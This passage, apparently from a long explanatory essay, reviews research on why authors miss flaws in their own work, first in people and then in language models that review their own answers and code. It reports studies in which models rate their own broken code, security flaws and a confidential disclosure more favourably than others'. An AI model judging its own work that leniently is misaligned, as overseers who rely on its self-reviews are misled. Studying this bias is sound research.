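All of these experiments have the weakness that the errors weren't the writers' own. Experimenters plant errors so that every essay contains the same number and so that they know the student could recognise each one. Burgoyne avoided swapping pairs like "their" and "there" for this reason, since many people confuse them. But a student who does confuse them will make that error in a real draft and approve it on every rereading. Real drafts also contain slips that the writer has already failed to notice at least once. Burgoyne compares a planted error to an unwanted change by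 a copy editor. Knowing that there are errors to find also makes them easier to catch. Writers therefore probably miss a larger share of the errors in their real drafts than in these experiments. It is harder to say how much better a stranger would do, because a stranger can also miss slips and may also confuse "their" and "there".

### From spelling to meaning

The bus report's other flaw is that it leaves out the bridge closure. A writer can catch a typing error because it contradicts what they meant, but a missing explanation doesn't contradict anything. To notice the gap, the writer would have to work out what the page conveys to someone who has never heard of the closure.

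People are bad at this. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports written at the start of that year. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess what the first group had predicted on average. They should have ignored the actual earnings, which the first group had never seen, but their guesses leaned towards them. Camerer and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge and describe it with a simple formula:

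guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (the first group's prediction)

The value of w ranges from 0, where the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely, to 1, where they assume everyone else knows it too. Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. Someone with a w of 0.5 would guess the first group had said $3.50.

One of the reports suggests how this can happen. It said that an acquisition had cut Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably have less effect in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. The remark about 30 cents is one detail among many until the reader knows that earnings rose. Then it seems to be the most important detail in the report, and one that any careful reader would have used. Similarly, a writer who mentions roadworks by the river in passing on page four of the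 bus report may feel that the report has explained the third quarter.

Camerer and colleagues checked that the extra knowledge caused the bias. People who hadn't seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's predictions without any systematic bias. Learning the right answer after each guess didn't help, though only 13 people received this feedback and 19 did not. The bias also persisted when people earned a dollar for each accurate guess, but there was no unpaid group, so we can't tell whether the money reduced it. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

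In the best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge, in 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified three of 120 songs, or 2.5%, while the tappers had expected them to get half. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped and didn't realise how little of it reached the listener.

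The striking gap illustrates the curse, but it is weak evidence of how badly writers misjudge their readers. Tapping removes the melody and the words, while even a poor draft keeps most of what a reader needs. Someone might also answer 50% simply because they had no idea.

At least one finding about the curse of knowledge shrank when other researchers repeated it. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) reported that adults who know how an event turned out can find it harder to reason about what someone without that knowledge believes. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven experiments with large samples to test a narrower claim from that paper, that people misjudge others' beliefs more often when their own knowledge makes the wrong answer seem plausible. They found an effect in the same direction but estimated it at less than half the original size. The original study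 would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. This weakens the claim about plausibility more than it does the general idea that knowledge interferes with judging what others believe.

The situation in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* is closer to a maker's. Over several rounds, participants studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge affected their estimates. A writer who has spent a month on bus figures has been through a similar process and may no longer remember which facts were once new to them.

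Gaps in explanation are therefore better evidence of the blind spot than typing errors. Writers' knowledge helps them catch typing errors but makes gaps harder to notice, and the curse of knowledge has appeared in several quite different tasks. Elsa Bartlett's research on schoolchildren in the early 1980s came closer to actual revision than those tasks did. The children noticed unclear references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys, more readily in other people's texts than in their own. But children are still learning to revise, and adults may have learned to check for unclear references.

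The evidence for adults is mostly indirect. Camerer's students guessed numbers and Newton's tapped on tables, but neither group had to find gaps in their own drafts. Overestimating readers should make writers miss gaps, but these experiments didn't measure how many they would miss, or how many a colleague would find.

If the curse of knowledge is the main problem, setting the draft aside will help less than it might with typing errors. After two weeks the writer may have forgotten the wording of the sentence about the third quarter, but will still know that the bridge was closed.

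## Staying with a first solution and going easy on one's own reasons

A break from the draft won't correct a false belief either. If the writer who misread the revenue column later tests the belief that ridership rose all year, the test can fail in two ways. They may look only at figures that fit the belief, which psychologists call fixation. Or they may notice a weak reason but accept it because it is their own, which is leniency.

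Suppose the draft says that a fare cut in January brought in more riders. A fixated writer spends an hour checking the fares in the tables but never opens the page on routes. A lenient writer rereads "fares fell, so more people took the bus" and is satisfied, though if a colleague had written it, they would have asked for last year's figures. Telling the lenient writer to be stricter might work, but the fixated writer already believes they are being strict.

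### How a first solution steers the search

In a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, volunteers had to measure out 100 units of water with jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The answer is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After more problems with the same recipe, people got one such as measuring 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is quicker. Most people missed the shortcut but still got the right answer. They then got a problem like measuring 25 units with jugs of 28, 76 and 3. Here the recipe gives 42, and only the short method, 28 − 3, works. Many of them said the problem had no solution, while people who hadn't practised the recipe solved it quickly. Psychologists call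 this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. An idea that comes to mind at once in a familiar setting keeps people from considering others.

Expert chess players show the effect too. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe an experiment in which players looked for the shortest route to checkmate. The position contained a well-known five-move sequence called the smothered mate, and a less familiar mate in three. Every player quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who failed to find it saw the position again with one piece moved, so that only the three-move mate worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table shows how many found the shorter mate:

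| Players | Standard deviations above average | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea lowered these experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C players is weak evidence for this, because both groups scored zero and may still differ a lot in ability. But other chess problems gave similar results.

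The effect also persisted after the smothered mate was removed. Players who had first struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate. Equally strong players who saw only the altered position took 37 seconds, even though they knew it less well.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the players' eyes as they searched. The players were again Candidate Masters, and none of those who had both mates available found the shorter one, though they all said they had looked for it. Their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. The researchers propose a loop in which recognising a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it, and finding so much that fits makes the pattern look even more apt.

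For self-review, the players' mistaken account of their own search matters as much as the mate they missed. A writer who sincerely reports having looked for contrary evidence may be as wrong about that as these players were, whereas the diner with the calculator could fairly point to how they had checked the bill. A table with every figure ticked off is better evidence that the writer checked than their memory of checking.

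Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, replicated the effect and found a limit to it. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices (unrated club players). Each test position contained a move that looked like part of a familiar mate, but the mate didn't work. In one position the move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the part of the board around that move, whereas the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked elsewhere. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder, which no expert chose and most novices avoided.

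Players with no better idea may have had no reason to look away from the corner, so the eye movements don't prove that staring at it caused the failure. The figure of 8 in 17 is also rough, because it comes from only one position of the first kind. The contrast between good moves and blunders is still striking. In neither chess study did fixation make experts miss a serious flaw. They missed an improvement on a mate in five, which already wins the game, and when their first idea was bad they noticed in time. Chess may make blunders unusually easy to notice, because a player can work out the opponent's reply, while a writer rereading a false sentence about ridership has no opponent's reply to check it against.

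Research on design bears more directly on missed flaws. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave engineering students design problems, and half of the students also saw a sketch of an example solution. Those students produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more features with the example, including bad ones. One problem called for a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup, and the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces. The example had a straw, and students who had seen it were more likely to draw one anyway. Professional engineers showed a similar effect on a different problem.

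The students who drew a straw in the cup had read the rule against straws, so their designs had a real flaw. But the example came from the experimenters, so people can evidently fixate on a solution that isn't theirs, which makes fixation less of a special problem for makers. A colleague who reads the bus report may settle on the fare cut as firmly as the writer did, and would have to study the tables first to avoid this.

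### Wrong diagnoses in emergencies

Woods (1984) studied how nuclear control room crews handled simulated emergencies. As Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) summarise the results in *Prospective issues for error detection*, operators easily caught their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider to notice a wrong diagnosis.

Woods's later reviews state this finding less absolutely. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) review several studies of simulated and actual nuclear emergencies and conclude that wrong assessments were corrected "primarily" by other crew members with a fresh point of view. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook write that it "usually" takes such a person to break a fixation. Neither wording rules out that some crews corrected themselves. The person with the fresh view could also be a fellow crew member, not only a visiting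 expert.

Woods and colleagues use the term fixation only when people stick to an assessment over time and pass up opportunities to revise it. The assessment usually fits the early evidence, but the crew then overlooks or explains away new readings that don't fit. Some fixated crews repeat the same action or recheck the same instrument, even though it doesn't help. Others jump from one explanation to the next without ever considering the right one. Still others remain convinced that all is well whatever the instruments show, like a writer who reads 204,000 on page six and thinks that summers are always quiet.

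Crews have to ignore some warnings because false alarms can be frequent, and an operator who followed up every one might never form a coherent picture of the plant. The reading that should have changed the crew's mind is easy to identify afterwards, but at the time the crew had to pick it out from many others. Reviewers face a similar trade-off between missing flaws and raising false alarms.

As with the colleague who read the bus report, it is unclear why newcomers succeed. Woods and colleagues suggest that the immediate context hasn't biased them, but newcomers may also know more or arrive when more evidence is available. Separating these explanations would require comparing a newcomer with an equally well-informed member of the original crew at the same moment. In another study cited by Blavier and colleagues, Doireau and colleagues put the rate of detection by another person at only 30%.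 Outsiders did better if they were experts in the field, and if the error was a mistake rather than a slip.

Studies of people working alone give firmer numbers. Alexander describes a 1984 experiment in which Allwood had 16 people solve two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87% of their errors of execution but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people working with a database caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In one version of the task, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of the mistakes they made while reasoning about something new. In the other version, they missed 5% and 32%.

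These results mostly agree with Woods that people find mistakes harder to catch than slips, but the people studied were not blind to their mistakes. In Rizzo's study, people most often caught their mistakes about something new because a result looked strange. A search that fails to find a record it should find is a strong hint that something is wrong. Writers lack this kind of help, because a false sentence in a report looks much like a true one.

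Diaries make people seem even better at catching their own errors. *Detection of Everyday Errors* analysed nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes. In Sellen's diary research, as Alexander reports it, 75 people noted their errors and how they had discovered them, and only 15.6% of the errors took another person's intervention to discover. But a diary can't include an error that nobody noticed. In 1962, an observer in Barker's study watched nine hospital nurses give out medicines and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. Barker extrapolated this to about 51,000 errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports. Fixation probably isn't the main reason the nurses missed their errors, since more than a third of the 93 were omitted doses, which leave little to see.

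### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Leniency is hard to demonstrate, because a maker who approves a bad argument may be unable to tell that it is bad. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge the same argument both as their own and as a stranger's.

Participants answered short reasoning problems. One problem said that a shop sells apples among other fruit and that none of its apples are organic, and asked what follows for certain about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it isn't organic. Participants then wrote down their reasons and could change their answers as they did so, but few did. Later they read other participants' answers and arguments and decided whether to change their minds. In one case, the experimenters secretly presented participants' own answers and arguments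 as someone else's, and told them they had given a different answer.

Some people noticed the switch. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written themselves. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. So they could tell good arguments from bad ones better when they thought someone else had written them, and weren't simply hostile to strangers.

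This is more direct evidence of missed flaws than anything in the chess or proofreading studies. Someone who rejects their own invalid argument when it is presented as another person's is able to see the fault but missed it earlier. However, participants also rejected some valid arguments, which in a review would be false alarms.

The percentages probably don't measure leniency alone. The main result leaves out everyone who recognised their own argument, and those who didn't recognise it may be the people who had thought about it least. Besides changing the author's name, the switch gave participants a rival answer and told them it was theirs, so some may have been defending that answer. A cleaner test would change only the name. This is easy to do with a language model, because one can paste its answer into a new conversation and present it as anyone's work.

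One of Trouche's co-authors, Hugo Mercier, had already proposed an explanation with Dan Sperber in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). On their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. When people produce reasons, they therefore favour their own side and don't examine the reasons very closely. This is efficient in conversation, because the writer can say that the fare cut brought in more riders and look for a better explanation only if the colleague objects that ridership was already rising. People have to be more careful when they judge someone else's argument, because accepting a bad one could leave them with a false belief. Trouche's participants likewise judged an argument more strictly as its audience than as its authors. A writer who reviews their own work has no colleague to object, so they aren't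 prompted to look for a better reason.

Evans objected to the theory in a commentary titled *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* (2011). He argued that people also reason to imagine what might happen and to solve unfamiliar problems, which would be useful even with nobody to persuade. Allwood's participants offer some support, since they caught about half of their errors of method while working alone. Mercier and Sperber could reply that half of those catches began with a result that looked wrong, which served the same purpose as an objection from someone else. Trouche's experiments show that people go easy on their own reasons, but this can't settle the dispute, because people might do so just to save effort on a question they consider closed.

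### High opinions of one's own work

The high value makers place on their own work, which people also cite as evidence of leniency, doesn't imply that they missed a flaw. A potter can see the crack in a bowl they made and still prefer it to a better one from a shop.

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others one that was already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 for their boxes, and the others bid $0.48. In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid about $0.23 for their own. Other people offered $0.05 for these pieces and $0.27 for ones that experts had folded. The makers also expected others to value their work as highly as they did.

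This study shows that makers inflated their ratings, but it didn't test whether they missed flaws, because nobody asked them to look for bad folds. The effect is a particularly poor explanation of why people overlook flaws in unfinished work, because it depended on finishing. In a further experiment, people who completed their item bid $1.46 for it, while people who had to stop before the last steps bid $0.59. If the same is true of writing, the writer of the bus report should be less attached to a half-finished draft than to the final version.

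Researchers also overrate their papers' chances. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 25% of papers. Since at least half the forecasts were 70% or higher, the average forecast was at least 35%, even if all the others were zero. The forecasts were therefore too high on average, unless the authors who responded had unusually strong papers.

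Still, these authors were predicting what reviewers would do, and an author could know every weakness in a paper but expect the reviewers to miss them or not to mind. Authors who overrate all their papers can also still know which ones are better, so their rankings may be informative even when their forecasts aren't.

*Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (Berg, 2016) reports a field study in which 339 circus professionals predicted how well new acts would do with audiences. Berg checked the predictions against data from 13,248 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own.

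A lack of skill can't explain this, because the same creators did well with other people's acts. That makes Berg's study better evidence about authorship than the origami bids or the conference forecasts. But it too measures predictions of success. A juggler who overrates an act may have missed a flaw, or may have seen it and thought the audience wouldn't care. Creators also only lost their advantage over managers when judging their own acts; the result doesn't show that managers judged those acts better.

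The creators were better than managers at judging other people's acts, but this advantage weakened if their own poor ideas had succeeded before. A laboratory experiment suggested that the advantage came from producing ideas as well as evaluating them, whereas managers mostly evaluate. If that holds for reports, the best colleague to read a draft is someone who also writes reports, not someone who only approves them.

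## Language models reviewing their own work in the same conversation

When a user asks a language model to check the answer it has just given, that answer is still in the context window, in the model's own turn. In an early study of such checks, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Sometimes their scores even fell, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected.

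Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came to much the same conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers in general tasks just by commenting on them and trying again. Some studies that appeared to show improvement had given the model information from the answer key, and others had started from needlessly poor first answers, which are easy to improve. Feedback was usually the weak point because the models had trouble finding their own errors. Models did better with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running their code, or after extensive further training.

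These findings describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often backtrack while reasoning. But the early studies left open whether a model that misses its own error is unable to recognise it or is able to but does not, and this question still matters.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two possibilities by showing a model the same error in two places. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes. In the first version, the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own turn, as if the model had generated it, and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn there. In the second version, the same sentence follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. This time it objects and explains that the answer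 is 2.

A model that corrects the user's 3 evidently knows enough arithmetic, so if it lets its own 3 stand, ignorance isn't the reason. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate for own errors / correction rate for external errors)

"Own" here means only that the error is in the model's turn. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28.4% of those in its own turn, the ratio is 0.355 and the blind spot is one minus that, or 64.5%. The blind spot is zero if the model corrects both at the same rate, and negative if it corrects its own errors more often. Because it depends only on the ratio, the blind spot doesn't measure how well the model corrects errors overall, and rates of 8% and 2.84% would also give 64.5%.

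Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The second has maths word problems, with a mistake planted in one step of the solution and carried through to the answer. The third has harder maths, with errors that language models had really made. A correction counted only if the model reached the right final answer. These are the average correction rates for 14 open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download:

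| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's own turn | In its own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Maths word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. None of them reasoned at length before answering, either because their developers hadn't trained them to or because Tsui had switched that mode off. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

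Most companies don't let outsiders write text into a model's turn, so Tsui could test few commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the easiest questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn.

Claude Sonnet 4 more likely left the error uncorrected because "The answer is 3" looks finished than because the simple arithmetic fooled it. When the error is in the model's own output, nobody asks the model to review it. The model only has to continue the text, and after a complete answer the turn usually ends. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a whole reply and say something about the 3. The two versions therefore differ in the task as well as in where the error is. This is a little like comparing how often writers cross out a bad sentence unprompted with how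 often they object to one a colleague hands them. The benchmark shows that models often fail to correct errors they could correct, but it doesn't measure how well they review their work when a user asks them to.

### Why models let their own errors stand

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Developers train a model first on large amounts of text and then on example conversations, and the people who write or select these examples prefer polished answers. Tsui counted the words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several public collections of examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none, and 95% had at most one. In two large collections that reasoning models had generated, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on the ordinary collections therefore gets almost no examples of an assistant making an error and then correcting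 it.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although over 98% of the examples were not about maths. This suggests the model learned a general habit of correcting itself.

The improvement is large, but the percentage somewhat overstates it, because the model also got worse at correcting other people's errors. On the word problems, its correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own turn but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message. This gives a blind spot of 35%. If the rate for errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44%.

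A simpler intervention needed no training. Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. One example is Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, it corrected an average of 11.7% of the errors in its own turn across the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it corrected with reasoning on. The weights were the same throughout, so the model already had the ability to correct these errors.

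However, "Wait" also hints that the previous answer is wrong, since people and models rarely write it after a sentence that seems right to them. Every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so a model that always followed the hint would have done well. The experiment therefore can't show how often the word would cause a false alarm in a review by making a model abandon a right answer. The falling scores that Huang and colleagues reported are a reason to worry about this.

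Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded them at the last word of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences over many problems. This average is a direction in activation space that roughly represents whose turn the text belongs to. Tsui then left the error in the model's turn but shifted the activations towards the values they had when it was in the user's message, a technique called steering.

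On the word problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 1.9% of the errors in its own turn without steering and 25.8% with it. Shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%, and shifting them in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Stronger steering raised the rate to 31.4%, still less than half the 65.2% for errors in the user's message. At that strength, the model occasionally generated the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message. Steering also raised the correction rate on the other two sets of errors, although for the second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the effect on trivial questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

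This is good evidence that a model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. That record isn't the whole explanation, because "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction but worked better than steering. Tsui also points out that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the text's position in the conversation, since the two always change together.

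### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that someone else wrote into the model's turn. Models can sometimes detect such insertions. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether text in its turn was its own, it was right 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

More importantly, a planted error such as 1 + 1 = 3 resembles a slip, because it contradicts what the model would otherwise produce. An error that the model makes by itself may be a mistake in the psychologists' sense, where the model uses the same faulty knowledge to produce the answer and to check it.

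Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as part of a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had made 274 such errors on one collection of maths problems and caught 9.9%. (The formula is no use here. The correction rate for own errors is zero by definition, so catching even one external error would give a blind spot of 100%.)

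So of every 100 errors these models had missed, they caught between 4 and 11 when the error was moved to the user's message, and missed the rest in both places. This effect is much smaller than 64.5% suggests, and it is closer to what users want to know, because they ask models to check for errors the models really made.

Tsui regards these figures as a lower bound on the errors the models knew enough to catch. Some of the problems came from competition maths and may have been too hard. Without the two hardest sources, the models caught 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors in that collection. Noticing something wrong but not finding the right answer also counted as a failure. Some of the successes, however, may have been luck, because a model that ignores the user's solution and starts again will sometimes get the problem right. Larger models could also do much better. But for these three, where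 the error appeared was a minor part of the problem, and a reviewer with the same knowledge would have missed most of the same errors.

### Rating one's own code

A second line of research does ask the model for a review. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and other actions in three settings. In the baseline, the work appears in a user's message in a new context. In the previous-turn setting, the work is in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same work more favourably in the previous-turn or same-turn setting than in the baseline.

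One task was to fix reported problems in real software projects. The models rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely each fix was to be correct. The researchers checked each fix with the projects' own tests, so they could tell whether a generous rating was deserved.

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two working fixes got ratings of 9 and 6, and two broken ones got 7 and 3. The working fix has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairings of a working fix with a broken one, so AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings would give 0.5, and perfect ratings would give 1.

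GPT-5 misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of its own fixes when it rated them in a new context (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 8 in 100 when the fix was in its previous turn (0.92) and 11 in 100 when it rated the fix in the same turn (0.89).

The drop in AUROC means that GPT-5 raised its ratings of some fixes more than others, and the ratings that rose most were those of broken fixes. If it had been equally generous to every fix, say by adding one point to each, their order would have stayed the same, and so would AUROC. A team that accepts every fix rated 7 or higher would let through more bad code, and raising the threshold to 8 wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some broken fixes would now be rated above working ones.

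The effect also appeared when the models rated how risky an action was. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw when it counted as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Not every model showed the bias on every task, though, and the conversations were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues leave open how large the bias would be in a long working session.

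Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained on 600,000 examples of reasoning, corrected slightly more word problems when the error was in its own turn (91.6%) than when it was in the user's message (88.9%). But when Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 assess the risk of code, a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias.

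The results are compatible because the two studies measure different failures. In Tsui's benchmark, a model fails if it doesn't stop to reconsider, and training on reasoning makes it do so. In the other study, the user's question has already made the model reconsider, and the bias affects its verdict. A model can therefore think for a long time about its own code and still rate it too highly.

### Position and authorship

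Unlike a user's message, a model's earlier turn appears in the slot for the model's words, and the model normally wrote it. Khullar and colleagues tried to find out which of these two differences matters.

The researchers first varied what they told the model about who wrote the code. They kept the code in the user's message in a new context, and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. This is close to changing only the author's name, a cleaner test that the experiments on human reasoning lacked. The labels made little difference, and a model's average ratings under them were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

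They then had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's fixes in the same two settings, so the code appeared in Claude's own turn although GPT-5 had written it. AUROC was 0.99 in both settings, as high as when GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new context. Across models and tasks, the bias was usually strongest when the rater had actually written the work.

For code, then, neither position nor authorship did much harm alone, and the ratings got worse only when a model judged its own work in its own turn. GPT-5 judged its own fixes accurately when they appeared in a user's message, and Claude judged GPT-5's fixes accurately when they appeared in Claude's turn. The control with Claude also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that follow-up questions make any model rate any code generously.

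In other tasks, position alone evidently shifted models' judgments, but not always in their own favour. When models rated the risk of computer actions they hadn't taken, putting the action in their own turn still lowered some ratings. With essays they hadn't written, three of the ten models judged an essay less harmful on average when it appeared to be their own, and seven judged it more harmful.

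Position made an enormous difference in Tsui's experiments even though the models hadn't written the planted errors in either version, which seems to contradict the results for code. This is probably partly because nobody asked the models for a review. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) report supporting evidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two numbers was even, replaced its answer with the wrong one, and then asked for a final answer. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one. In some of these trials it had also received advice against the answer it saw, which will have made it more likely to switch. Still, a direct question seems to get a model to reject many errors in its own turn that it might otherwise leave alone.

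The same researchers found that the stated author of an answer can, after all, affect whether a model changes it. In their main experiment, Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, sometimes received advice that supposedly came from another model, and then chose again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, this difference disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

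Gemma's first answers were mostly right, so sticking to one wasn't necessarily an error. But seeing its first answer also made Gemma too confident. When it got no advice and couldn't see that answer, its confidence almost exactly matched what the evidence justified. When it could see the answer, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had no new evidence. Gemma gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer. After such advice, its confidence in that answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, its confidence was only about 9 points too high, so the two biases partly cancelled out.

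This is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of labels on code ratings. Perhaps telling a model that it wrote the text in a user's message can't create the bias, but telling it that someone else wrote text it would otherwise take for its own can remove the bias. That would explain both results, but the models and tasks differed so much that other explanations are just as plausible. A direct test would leave a model's own code in its previous turn and tell it that another model had written the code.

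Models also need some way to treat their own writing differently when nobody tells them whose it is. G. and Lindsey (2026) offer a clue in *From Simulation to Enaction*, where they measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word. Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain when it read text it had generated than when it read other models' answers to the same questions. It was also less uncertain when the text was in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it. The two effects were separate, and uncertainty was lowest when both applied. Before the model was trained as an assistant, it was no less uncertain when reading its own text, and position had only a slight effect.

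The code ratings show the same pattern of two factors combining, with authorship and position doing harm together. Another experiment by G. and Lindsey may explain why labels have so little effect. When Llama reported whether someone had inserted text into its answer, it relied on a different internal mechanism from the one that affected its uncertainty, so a statement about authorship might not affect the second mechanism. This is speculative, because a model can be sure of the next word without approving of the previous one, and G. and Lindsey didn't ask the model to look for errors.

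If the bias does depend on real authorship, tests with planted errors will overstate how well models review their own work. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a reviewer on GPT-5's code would measure an AUROC of 0.99, even in the settings where GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 on the same code. Song's comparison of the original session with a fresh one also used planted errors, so it may have understated the harm of reviewing in the original session when the errors are the model's own.

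## What a fresh copy of the same model still shares with the author

A new session clears the conversation but leaves the weights unchanged. A fresh copy of the model therefore shares the maker's false beliefs, its gaps in ability and its taste.

Suppose a model writing a proof relies on a false lemma, a minor result used to prove the main one. The lemma is that any whole number n above 1 that divides 2ⁿ − 2 is prime. It looks right because it works for every number up to 340. For example, 3, 5 and 7 all pass the test (7 divides 126), while 4, 6, 8 and 9 fail it. The first exception is 341, which divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 but isn't prime, since it equals 11 × 31.

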